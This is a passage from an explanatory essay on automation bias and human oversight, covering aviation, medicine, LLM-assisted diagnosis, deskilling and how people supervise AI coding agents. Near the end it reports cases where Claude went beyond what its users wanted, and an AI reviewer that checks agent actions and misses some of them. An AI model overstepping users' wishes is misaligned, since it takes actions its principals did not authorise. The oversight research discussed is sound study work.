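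But this result is less secure than the simulator results. The two groups took part in separate studies, so some of the difference may come from who was in each group, and a later attempt to replicate the finding failed. The evidence that false marks led specialists to recall healthy women was also weak. This is not very surprising, because detection systems of that period marked so many harmless features that their users got plenty of practice at dismissing marks.

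A newer type of aid produced much clearer commission errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch, Xue Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that they said came from an AI system. Each suggestion was a category for the whole mammogram, on the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a case is, and some were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category in about 80 per cent of cases when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent, so even they were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. An overall category is closer to a command than a mark is, because it is the answer the radiologist has to give.

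### Effort, overrating and shared responsibility

Researchers have proposed three main causes of automation bias. People may follow the machine to save effort, they may think it is better than it is, or they may feel that the responsibility is partly the machine's. The first explanation has the best support.

Skitka tested whether people favour a computer's advice even when checking the other evidence takes no effort. In one of three studies based on written scenarios, 61 students imagined supervising a nuclear reactor. For half of them, the computer recommended an emergency shutdown while the gauges showed nothing wrong, and for the other half it was the reverse. Students were told how reliable each source was and then made a decision. The reliabilities varied from one question to the next. On a scale from −1 (always siding with the gauges) to +1 (always siding with the computer), the average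 was 0.04. Students tended to favour whichever source was more reliable and showed no overall preference for the computer. The other two studies gave similar results.

Skitka concluded that people in the simulator did not look for contrary evidence, and that they would have given it proper weight if they had seen it. This is plausible, and it agrees with the shorter discussions among the crews with electronic checklists. Still, reading a percentage on a page is very different from flying an aircraft with an alarm sounding. The students also varied widely even though their average was near zero, with some consistently siding with the computer and others with the gauges.

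In the scenarios, students also tended to side with whichever source recommended action, which may contribute to commission errors. The average was 0.36 in the computer's favour when the computer recommended the shutdown, and 0.38 in the gauges' favour when the gauges indicated one. The effect was stronger when doing nothing was more dangerous. A false fire warning recommends action when doing nothing could be fatal, so some of the pilots who shut down an engine might have done the same if a dial had indicated a fire. Cockpit alerts mostly tell people to do something, so this effect is hard to separate from deference to computers.

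The evidence that people overrate the machine is weaker than one might expect. In the 1999 experiment, the aid announced 94 per cent of events. Its users thought it had announced about 81 per cent, yet they still followed most of its wrong instructions. Those who thought it gave more wrong instructions followed fewer of them. (Skitka's text describes the opposite relationship, but it treats a high estimate of the aid's failures as a sign of high perceived reliability.) The students made these estimates at the end, however, so lower trust may have led them to check the gauges more, or checking may have lowered their trust by showing them more of the aid's mistakes.

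There is also some evidence that people follow a machine's advice because they feel it shares responsibility for the task. Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" missed more events and followed more wrong instructions, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.66. They completed this questionnaire afterwards too, so their answers may partly reflect how they explained their behaviour to themselves. People often put less effort into a task when they share it with others, and Skitka suggested that the same can happen when they share it with a computer.

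If so, adding a second human might not help much. In Skitka's next experiment, students working in pairs made as many errors as students working alone, though the co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve and were hardly free to watch the screen. Neither telling participants that they must verify the aid's instructions nor adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made a significant difference. Teaching them about automation bias reduced commission errors from an average of 3.84 out of six to 2.59, but had no effect on omission errors. Perhaps such warnings work better when the aid gives an instruction for people to doubt than when it stays silent and nothing reminds them to check.

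Making some of the professional pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect either. Pilots who already felt more accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. But conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check, so an airline might not get the same result by raising everyone's sense of responsibility.

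### Advice from language models

Unlike a cockpit aid, which covers a fixed set of events, a language model will answer almost any question, usually in confident and well-organised prose. Professionals now consult language models about problems that no one designed them for. Experiments with planted errors show that people tend to follow this advice even against other evidence, as they do with cockpit aids.

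Ihsan Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half the doctors received sound advice on every case, while the other half received advice with errors that the researchers had inserted for three cases. Average diagnostic accuracy was 84.9 per cent in the first group and 73.3 per cent in the second, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

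That figure is an average over all six cases. If the errors did no harm in the three cases with sound advice, the drop in the other three would have been nearer 28 points. The trial had no group of doctors working without AI, so we can't tell whether the flawed advice was worse than none. And because the researchers planted the errors, the result doesn't measure how often a current model would mislead a doctor in practice. The trial does show that even people who had substantial training and had volunteered for a study of AI advice could still be misled by it.

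Management consultants have made similar mistakes when nobody had planted the errors. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Edward McFowland and colleagues (2023) gave realistic work to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who used it worked about 25 per cent faster and produced markedly better results. Another task required them to combine spreadsheet figures with details from interviews, and the model tended to get it wrong. About 84 per cent of consultants working alone reached the right answer, compared with 60 to 70 per cent of those using the model, even though the interviews that contradicted it were in their own files. Models are much better now, so that task is probably out of date, but consultants will still have trouble telling in advance which tasks a model handles badly.

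The largest recent experiments are with the general public. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) introduced the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, so that it overrides intuition and deliberate reasoning. In three experiments, 1,372 people answered questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose problems invite a quick but wrong answer. In one well-known problem from the test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be wrong half the time.

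The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* reports that participants accepted a chatbot's wrong answers 80 per cent of the time. Many people get these questions wrong unaided, so this figure overstates how often the chatbot misled them, and the change in accuracy is a better measure of the harm. According to a summary by Winsome Marketing, accuracy was 15 percentage points lower than without AI when the chatbot was wrong, and 25 points higher when it was right.

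On those figures, a chatbot that was wrong half the time still raised average accuracy by about 5 points. Accuracy would have stayed the same if the chatbot had been right in 37.5 per cent of cases, since 0.375 × 25 equals 0.625 × 15. The chatbot helped partly because people tend to get these questions wrong by themselves. Someone already good at them would gain less from correct answers and lose more from wrong ones.

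*Research finds AI users scarily willing to surrender their cognition to LLMs* (2026) reports that Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender "not inherently irrational", because relying on a system that is statistically better than the user can improve results. In their experiments, people who saw AI as authoritative were more likely to be misled, while those who scored higher on a test of fluid intelligence consulted it less and overruled it more often when it was wrong. This is better evidence than Skitka's that trust plays a role, though it is still a correlation.

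Their broader claim is that AI amounts to a third system of thinking, alongside the fast intuition and slow deliberation that psychologists usually distinguish. The experiments do not really require this. Skitka's students behaved much the same way with a simple prompt in the corner of a screen, and their behavior could be explained without a third system. However, a chatbot's answers are often harder to check. The students could have found the right answer by glancing at a gauge, whereas a chatbot user often has to work through the problem to discover that the answer is wrong, by which point the chatbot has saved no effort.

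### When explanations help

One common proposal is for the machine to explain its advice, so that people can see when the reasoning is bad. The results have mostly been disappointing. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal, Tongshuang Wu and colleagues tested whether explanations helped people judge the tone of reviews and answer questions from a law school entrance test. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong, because people took the presence of reasons as evidence for the answer.

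*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Sarah Jabbour, David Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) found that explaining an AI model's advice did little to protect clinicians from being misled by it. The researchers asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States to diagnose patients with acute breathing problems. Some of the AI advice came from models the researchers had deliberately biased, for instance towards diagnosing pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The explanations highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model.

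| Change from clinicians' unaided accuracy of 73% | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AI model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased models' explanations often highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as bone, which should have been a warning. Yet the explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 lost points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The biased models also did about four times as much harm as the standard model did good, so a hospital would need to be fairly sure which kind it had bought.

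Explanations reduce over-reliance on an AI when they make its answers easier to check. Helena Vasconcelos, Matthew Jörke and colleagues (2023) showed this with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Participants had to decide which exit a maze led to, and an AI suggested one, sometimes highlighting its proposed path. For small mazes, which people could solve at a glance, the highlighting made no difference to over-reliance. For large ones it reduced over-reliance, because checking whether a highlighted line runs through a wall is much quicker than solving the maze. Explanations that were harder to follow helped less, and people relied less on the AI's wrong answers when they could earn more money for a correct one.

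These results fit the earlier calculation about when a check is worth making. A good explanation makes a check easier or helps the user catch a larger share of errors; otherwise it only adds to the reading. Highlighted patches on an X-ray show which areas influenced a model's output, but a clinician still has to make the diagnosis to know whether the model was right. Checking a chatbot's paragraph of reasoning may take as long as solving the original problem, while a link to the exact passage in a drug reference can settle a question about dosage in seconds.

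Giuseppe Romeo and Daniela Conti reached a similar view in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (2025), an *AI & Society* review of 35 studies. They found that explanations often made systems more acceptable to users without making decisions more accurate. Technical or misleading explanations could increase misplaced trust, particularly among less experienced professionals who knew little about AI. They recommended explanations that prompt people to verify the answer themselves. That is sensible, but verification takes some of the time the machine was supposed to save, and an employer who bought the system for its speed may be reluctant to allow it.

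## Does deeper automation make people less able to step in?

A supervisor who notices that a machine has failed often has to take over the work at short notice. In laboratory experiments, people tend to cope worse with a failure when the machine was doing more of the task. Researchers who tested professional operators in a realistic control room did not find this pattern. People may also lose a skill when a machine does the work, or never learn it. The evidence for this comes from separate studies, which are recent and fairly small.

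### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the classic explanation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and cockpits. She argued that designers automate the parts of a job they can specify in advance and leave the operator with whatever they could not work out how to automate. The operator also has to watch the machine and take over if it fails.

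Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without practice. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level, such as a higher temperature, smoothly and with few adjustments, while beginners overshoot, correct and overshoot again. An expert who has spent years watching an automatic controller may perform like a beginner. If the temperature starts to swing, she can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or she has misjudged her own correction.

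The operator also needs to know how the plant behaves. People recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and Bainbridge thought they develop this kind only by using it and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. The operator must also know what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

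An operator usually takes over because something has gone wrong, so someone who is out of practice has to do a harder job than normal. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. She also thought the problem might be slow to appear. Many of the people supervising automated plants in 1983 could still draw on their experience of running them by hand, but their successors would not have that experience.

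Bainbridge also anticipated the problem with the hourly plot on the Royal Majesty. Managers often make operators fill in a log to keep them attentive, but she pointed out that people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are."

Bainbridge did not test this whole argument experimentally, and some studies she cited complicate it. In one, pilots using an autopilot reported planning less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency. The researchers suggested that the autopilot freed pilots to think about other things in an emergency.

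Her argument also doesn't imply that automation causes more accidents overall. Suppose that crews flying by hand get into serious difficulty on 10 flights in every 100,000 and fail to recover in 5 per cent of those cases, which makes 0.5 accidents per 100,000 flights. If automation cuts the number of difficult flights to 1, but crews then fail to recover in 30 per cent of cases, the rate falls to 0.3. These figures are invented, but they show that crews can become six times as likely to fail in a crisis while flying becomes safer. The loss of ability still matters, because it cancels part of the benefit and because an airline may be relying on its pilots to recover more often than they can.

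### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. Search teams recovered the flight recorders from the seabed 23 months later. France's civil aviation investigators, the BEA, used them to reconstruct the flight's last minutes in their *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

The aircraft was cruising on autopilot at about 35,000 feet, at night and in cloud. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals then probably blocked the Pitot probes, which measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The flight computers also switched to a mode without the protections that normally keep pilots from stalling the aircraft.

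The procedure for this failure was to hold a suitable pitch and thrust. The speed on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds. But the co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up sharply, and the aircraft lost speed as it climbed to about 38,000 feet. It then stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but the co-pilot mostly kept raising it. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and did not recognise the stall either. The aircraft hit the sea less than three minutes after he returned.

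Much of this fits Bainbridge's argument. Automation handled the routine flying, and the pilots had to take over in thin air and turbulence, with unreliable instruments and controls that responded in unfamiliar ways. Practice was scarce too. The more experienced co-pilot had 6,547 flying hours, but before this trip he had not landed an A330 since 9 March. He had flown the outward leg to Rio partly to get the recent experience he needed to keep his qualification.

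However, the BEA found that neither co-pilot had ever trained to fly by hand at high altitude. It did not show that they had lost a skill they once had. They had practised stalls in a simulator at about 10,000 feet, in exercises where they expected the warning. At cruising height an aircraft flies much closer to the angle at which it stalls, so more hand flying at low altitude might not have prepared them for what happened. The crew responded to the autopilot's disconnection almost at once, so they were not complacent in the sense of missing the failure, but they did not understand what had caused it.

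Several other causes had little to do with practice:

- Airbus and Air France knew that the probes could ice up and had begun to replace them. Air France had modified its first aircraft on 30 May, the day before flight 447 took off.
- The computers detected that the speeds were inconsistent, but no message told the pilots so.
- The flight director, a pair of bars that guide the pilot's steering, disappeared and came back several times. At one point it was indicating a climb.
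- The stall warning stopped whenever the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected the data behind it. When the pilot lowered the nose, the data became valid and the warning started again, which could have made the correct action seem wrong.
- The captain had not clearly told the two co-pilots which of them was in charge. He had implicitly chosen the less experienced one.

Bainbridge warned that designers' errors can be a major source of trouble and argued that automatic systems should fail obviously, so the display problems fit the wider theme of her paper. But those problems could also have confused a pilot with plenty of practice.

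The BEA also examined earlier incidents in which airspeed readings had failed in cruise. Other crews had also failed to carry out the emergency manoeuvre, and almost all of those who heard a stall warning thought it was irrelevant. But they stayed close to their flight paths, partly why the airline, the manufacturer and the regulators thought the risk was under control. Since gaps in training were common but rarely led to an accident like this one, lack of practice can be only part of the explanation.

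### The degree of automation as a dose

To find out whether more automation makes people respond worse, researchers compare versions of a system that do more or less of the task, since a single accident can't show this. They can often rank two versions, because one does everything the other does and more. But the degree of automation has no unit, unlike a drug dose, so they can't say that one version is twice as automated as another.

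Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, illustrates the ranking with a collision-avoidance aid for pilots. The aid could display all nearby aircraft, or only the one most likely to be a threat. If it also helps with the decision, it could offer a choice of manoeuvres or tell the pilot to climb. Displaying all aircraft is the lowest degree of automation, and telling the pilot to climb is the highest. The order of the other two is less obvious, because displaying only the likeliest threat takes over more of the analysis, while offering a choice of manoeuvres begins to take over the decision.

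*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled data from 18 experiments that varied the degree of automation. It examined people's performance when the automation worked and when it failed, their workload, and their situation awareness (their grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next).

While the automation worked, performance improved as the degree of automation rose, and workload tended to fall. When it failed, people with more automation performed worse and had poorer situation awareness. This harm was most likely when the system chose the action rather than only analysing information. That fits the icing experiment, in which wrong commands hurt pilots' performance more than wrong information did.

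Wickens calls this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The pattern is better established than the explanation that attributes it to situation awareness. He describes automation's effect on situation awareness as weak, though statistically significant. He also cautions that the correlation between situation awareness and performance after a failure does not show that one causes the other.

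In one experiment, participants moved a simulated robotic arm, of the kind NASA uses, around hazards to a target. Some steered it by hand, some steered with the help of a line on the screen showing the correct path, and some supervised an autopilot that followed the line. Participants trained and then completed six trials in which everything worked. On the next trial, the researchers entered the wrong coordinates, so the line led into a table. The warning that the arm was close to a hazard also failed. People using the autopilot had been faster and more accurate than the others on normal trials, but they did worst on this one. The line alone had helped people on normal trials and did little harm when it was wrong.

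Participants in this experiment had only a few hours of practice, so their poor response was not caused by the fading of a long-established skill. Wickens and his colleagues could predict the size of the effect with a model of how people divide their gaze between displays, which suggests that many participants did not notice the problem in time. This is largely the same complacency found in the monitoring experiments. People may respond worse to the failure of a highly automated system even if they are still just as capable of doing the task themselves.

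An air traffic control experiment supports this interpretation. Forty-eight people with experience of the work used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. After several blocks of good advice, it recommended a manoeuvre that would send an aircraft towards a third one. Half the participants also had a side-view display of the aircraft's altitudes. They coped with this first failure much better than the other half and answered more questions about the traffic correctly. A display cannot restore a lost skill mid-session, so the others probably lacked information about the current situation. The experiment didn't include failures of a less automated aid, so it doesn't show how much the degree of automation contributed.

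### Does the trade-off appear in real control rooms?

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning think the evidence for the lumberjack effect is weak for complex work. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they tested its predictions with expert operators carrying out realistic control tasks in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant, and did not find the predicted trade-off.

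In a 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning listed the studies behind their doubts, most of them from the simulator laboratory of the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. Elsewhere, they argue that complex technological systems differ from simple ones in kind and not just in degree, so they would rather base design principles on studies of realistic work than extrapolate from simple tasks.

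Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that features of the simulation, the measures and the results limited what Jamieson and Skraaning could conclude. The title distinguishes finding no effect of degree of automation (DOA) from properly testing the lumberjack effect, which is a claim about people who benefit from automation and then lose it. If the more automated version of a system barely changes how operators work, they lose little when it fails, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether a more helpful system would leave them worse off.

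The lack of an effect is also hard to interpret because expert operators are scarce, so studies of them tend to be small enough to miss a real effect. Still, applying the laboratory result to a power plant requires evidence that it holds there, and criticising one negative study doesn't provide it.

The two sets of results may be compatible. Control-room operators work in teams, with alarms, written procedures and regular training for failures, any of which might make up for what one person misses. They may also use the attention that automation frees to keep track of the rest of the plant. People in other jobs don't always do this. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, describe a simulator study in which pilots' minds wandered more at higher levels of automation when they weren't interacting with the system. The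 pilots tended to think about unrelated things instead of planning ahead.

According to a 2014 review of driving studies, *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving*, drivers who do other things while the car drives have poorer situation awareness than people driving manually. A highly automated car gives drivers more opportunity to do other things than cruise control does, because cruise control still requires them to watch the road.

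The lumberjack effect therefore gives designers a good reason to test how people handle a system's failures, especially if the system chooses actions for them. But designers can't use it to reliably estimate how badly a trained crew will do.

### Losing a skill to AI, or never learning it

To find out whether an established skill fades, researchers have to test people without the machine after they have used it for some time. An experiment that lasts a few hours can't show this. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues ran such a test for colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, in a 2025 study in The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology.

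Four centres in Poland introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies, but doctors there still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the system arrived with those from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after. These were experienced doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

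This is worrying, because each missed adenoma is a missed chance to prevent cancer. But the study was observational and included only 19 doctors. Nobody randomly assigned them to work with or without AI over those months, and the patients examined without it afterwards may have differed from the earlier ones in ways the researchers could not fully adjust for. Other changes at the centres, such as a heavier workload, might also have contributed.

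Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors may still have been able to recognise an adenoma. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. They may have got used to waiting for the system to highlight something, and so searched less thoroughly when it was off. The result is the same for the patient, but a doctor could probably go back to searching carefully faster than she could relearn what an adenoma looks like.

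Someone who uses AI from the beginning may never acquire the skill. In How AI Impacts Skill Formation, a randomised experiment from 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers complete short tasks with a Python library that was new to them, about half with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, taken without AI, those who had used the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The assistant had saved them only about two minutes, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

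Because Shen and Tamkin assigned the assistant at random, their study is better evidence of cause and effect than the colonoscopy study. But it covered only one session, and the programmers took the quiz straight afterwards, so it can't show whether the gap would persist after months of work. Programmers who asked the assistant to explain things tended to score higher than those who had it write the code, but they chose their own approach and may have been more interested in learning to begin with.

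In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They argue that long use of agents weakens the abilities people need to oversee them, and that newcomers may never develop those abilities. The concern is reasonable, but their paper is a position paper that draws on other people's findings. Neither the colonoscopy study nor the programming experiment measured how well people oversee an AI system. The programming result is more relevant, since a person who doesn't understand a library will struggle to judge code that uses it.

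### Which of these losses affects knowing what the work is for?

People can lose a skill without forgetting its purpose. A doctor who has become worse at spotting adenomas still knows why she is looking for them. Losing awareness of the current situation is a separate problem, and usually temporary. A driver who looks up from his phone may need several seconds to understand the traffic around him, but he remembers where he is going. The crew of flight 447 had lost track of what their aircraft was doing, but they knew they had to keep it flying.

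People often learn what a job is for by doing it, so never learning to do the work is more likely to affect their understanding of its purpose. At the invented ferry company, a dispatcher who once worked on the quay would know that the morning boat carries hospital patients and that their bus is often late. One who joined after the automated system arrived might know only the share of boats that leave on time. He could run the system well, but he would have less reason to suspect that the service had got worse if that share went up.

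Bainbridge argued that a person can't check a fast computer's decisions one by one, and can only judge more generally whether they are acceptable. To do that, the dispatcher needs some idea, from outside the system, of what a good outcome is. Working on the quay is one way to get it, but the company could also explain the job's purpose to new staff or have them talk to passengers. No study described here tested whether people who learn a job through automation understand its purpose less well. Shen and Tamkin's quiz, for example, tested knowledge of a programming library, and someone could lack that knowledge while knowing exactly what their program was meant to do.

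## How well do people supervise AI agents?

The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment used an AI assistant while they worked, whereas people who use an AI agent hand over the whole task and judge the result afterwards. In a recent experiment, people who did this left most hidden errors in place and were usually confident that the faulty work was correct. Records of everyday use show that people also approve nearly every action an agent asks permission to take, though most of those actions are probably harmless.

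### Reviewing work that you did not follow

An agent works in a loop. It plans how to make progress, acts using the tools available to it, observes the outcome, and repeats (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, 2026). An agent asked to add a billing feature to a program might read a dozen files, edit three, run some tests, fix what failed and report that it has finished. The software around it can pause for a person's approval at some steps, but much of the work happens between those pauses.

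Checking an agent's work is harder than checking was for Skitka's students, who only had to glance at a gauge. Someone who receives a finished program has the code, the agent's summary and perhaps some passing tests, and she has to work out what might be wrong before she can look for it. If she had written the billing code herself, she would probably remember hesitating over how to treat refunds, but when an agent has made that choice, nothing in the result marks it as doubtful.

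She can ask the agent to check its own work, but if it got the refund rules wrong, its tests may contain the same mistake. The Royal Majesty's hourly plot had the same weakness, because its positions came from the GPS it was supposed to check.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about how they check its work. Some checked less on purpose. One said they examined the output at first, then became "mindless" once the system seemed to be doing a good job. Another scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked. Others realised only later that they had stopped checking, including one who found that an AI had cited an article that did not exist.

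### An experiment with hidden defects

The researchers then tested 36 people aged 19 to 35, most of whom rated their Python programming skill as intermediate. Each person completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced correct code for one task, visibly faulty code for another and code with a hidden defect for the third. The visibly faulty code failed the supplied checks and a comment explained the problem, while the code with the hidden defect passed the checks.

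Participants' code had to pass a set of checks before they could hand in a task. The researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement. Participants could also read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and reread the requirements.

They fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39 per cent. (One result is missing.) In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the code faulty (79 per cent), they rated their confidence that it met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was hardly higher when they had fixed the defect, so it was little guide to whether the code was still faulty.

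In one task, participants needed a program to add up the charges on each member's account. Approved charges count towards the total, refunds reduce it, and cancelled charges have no effect. The agent's code treated refunds like cancellations and ignored them. If a member had paid $40 and then received a full refund, the code would have given a total of $40 instead of zero.

Rerunning the example supplied with the task might not reveal the mistake. Testing a cancelled charge was a more thoughtful check because it concerned one of the requirements, but the code handled cancellations correctly. To find the mistake, a participant had to test a refund or read the refund code closely. A participant who saw the wrong total still had to realise that it was wrong and correct the code.

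Nine of 12 participants fixed this defect, but only 1 of 12 fixed the one in a timetable task. The program had to merge overlapping classes in the same room. The agent's code also merged classes when one started exactly as the other ended, because it used a "less than or equal to" sign instead of a "less than" sign.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in each of the 71 tasks.

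| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Participants rarely accepted the code without checking it further, but in 23 tasks their only checks were general ones, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work. Divided attention is unlikely to be the main reason they missed so much, because they had no competing task, and people without one caught nearly every failure in the 1993 monitoring experiment. These participants had to think of the right question to ask, whereas someone monitoring a faulty engine gauge can see it move into the red zone.

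Knowing more about programming seems to have helped participants fix the hidden defects. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of them, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the code, so the difference doesn't show that slower work leads to better checking. Participants also spent 62 per cent of their time not typing when they caught the defect, compared with 43 per cent when they missed it, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. An employer who judged supervision by how busy people looked could easily get it wrong. Eye movements and heart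 rate did not reliably distinguish success from failure.

### Does a visible failure make people more careful?

Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure briefly made people more careful and that a single success was enough to reassure them. One participant described treating the agent's later work as suspect after noticing an obvious error.

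The numbers only partly fit this explanation. When the hidden defect came before the visible failure in a round, participants fixed 39 per cent. If a failure made them more careful and the effect then wore off, their success rate should have risen above 39 per cent and then returned to it. It was 50 per cent straight after the failure but 9 per cent after an intervening success, far below the starting level. The 11 tasks also came from just six people. The difference survived an adjustment for task difficulty, but the researchers call it suggestive, and chance may explain a good deal of it.

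The evidence that people improved between rounds is better. Participants fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects in the first round. The researchers then showed them how their solutions had done, and they fixed 18 of 35 in the next round. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but when they did, they were better at recognising a defect. One participant, after failing a task they had felt sure of, began to suspect "a trap in the questions". Because everyone received the results, the study can't separate the effect of feedback from that of practice. Most people who use agents at work never see a list of the defects they let through.

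We can't use the overall figure of 39 per cent to estimate how many errors people miss in their own work. The researchers planted the defects in small tasks, and success ranged from 8 to 75 per cent between tasks, so six different defects could have given a very different average. Participants may have been more careful than usual because the agent's code was faulty in four of the six tasks, or less careful because nothing depended on the code. One participant said the tasks felt too low-stakes to deserve much effort. Nobody worked without the agent, so we don't know how many of these mistakes the participants would have made on their own.

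### Approving what an agent asks to do

Many agents also ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic, which makes the programming agent Claude Code, has published figures on how users respond. The data are the company's own, and it used them to promote "auto mode", in which another AI model reviews the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to.

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93 per cent of permission prompts. It described the problem as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the share at 97 per cent.

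A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. If 97 per cent of the commands are harmless and useful, users should approve 97 per cent of them. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. It contrasts users' approval of commands with their response to the plans Claude presents, 39 per cent of which they reject. But a user may reject a plan simply because she prefers a different design.

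Plans are also easier to judge than individual commands. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most permission prompts show only a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a command to run a set-up script. The command looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script, which the prompt doesn't show.

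Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study to see whether people would refuse dangerous commands. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not really run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. About 17 per cent refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

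That decline is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue so far, but testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session, so fatigue can't account for most of the failures. The testers had no projects of their own at stake, so they may have cared less than ordinary users would. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to show the dangerous command, or how many testers had already answered 50 prompts. If people who approved prompts quickly were more likely to reach 50, the testers in that group may have been less careful from the start.

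The automatic reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The people it was compared with mostly clicked through, and a careful person might do much better than they did. In March, Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its users wanted, and it missed 17 per cent. The company wrote that switching to the automatic reviewer was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approved every action by hand.

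A calculation with mostly invented figures shows why people might stop taking the prompts seriously. Suppose a programmer answers 200 prompts a day, spends five seconds on each, and one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous. She will see a dangerous prompt about every 50 working days. If she catches 13.6 per cent of them, as Anthropic's testers did, she will stop one about every 368 working days, after roughly 100 hours of answering prompts. Checking them is worthwhile only if the average dangerous command would do more than 100 hours' worth of damage.

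Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 62 per cent of Claude Code users had at some point either skipped permission checks altogether or told the tool not to ask again about shell commands, which act directly on the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks switched off. The 97 per cent figure therefore covers only the permission prompts that users still see.

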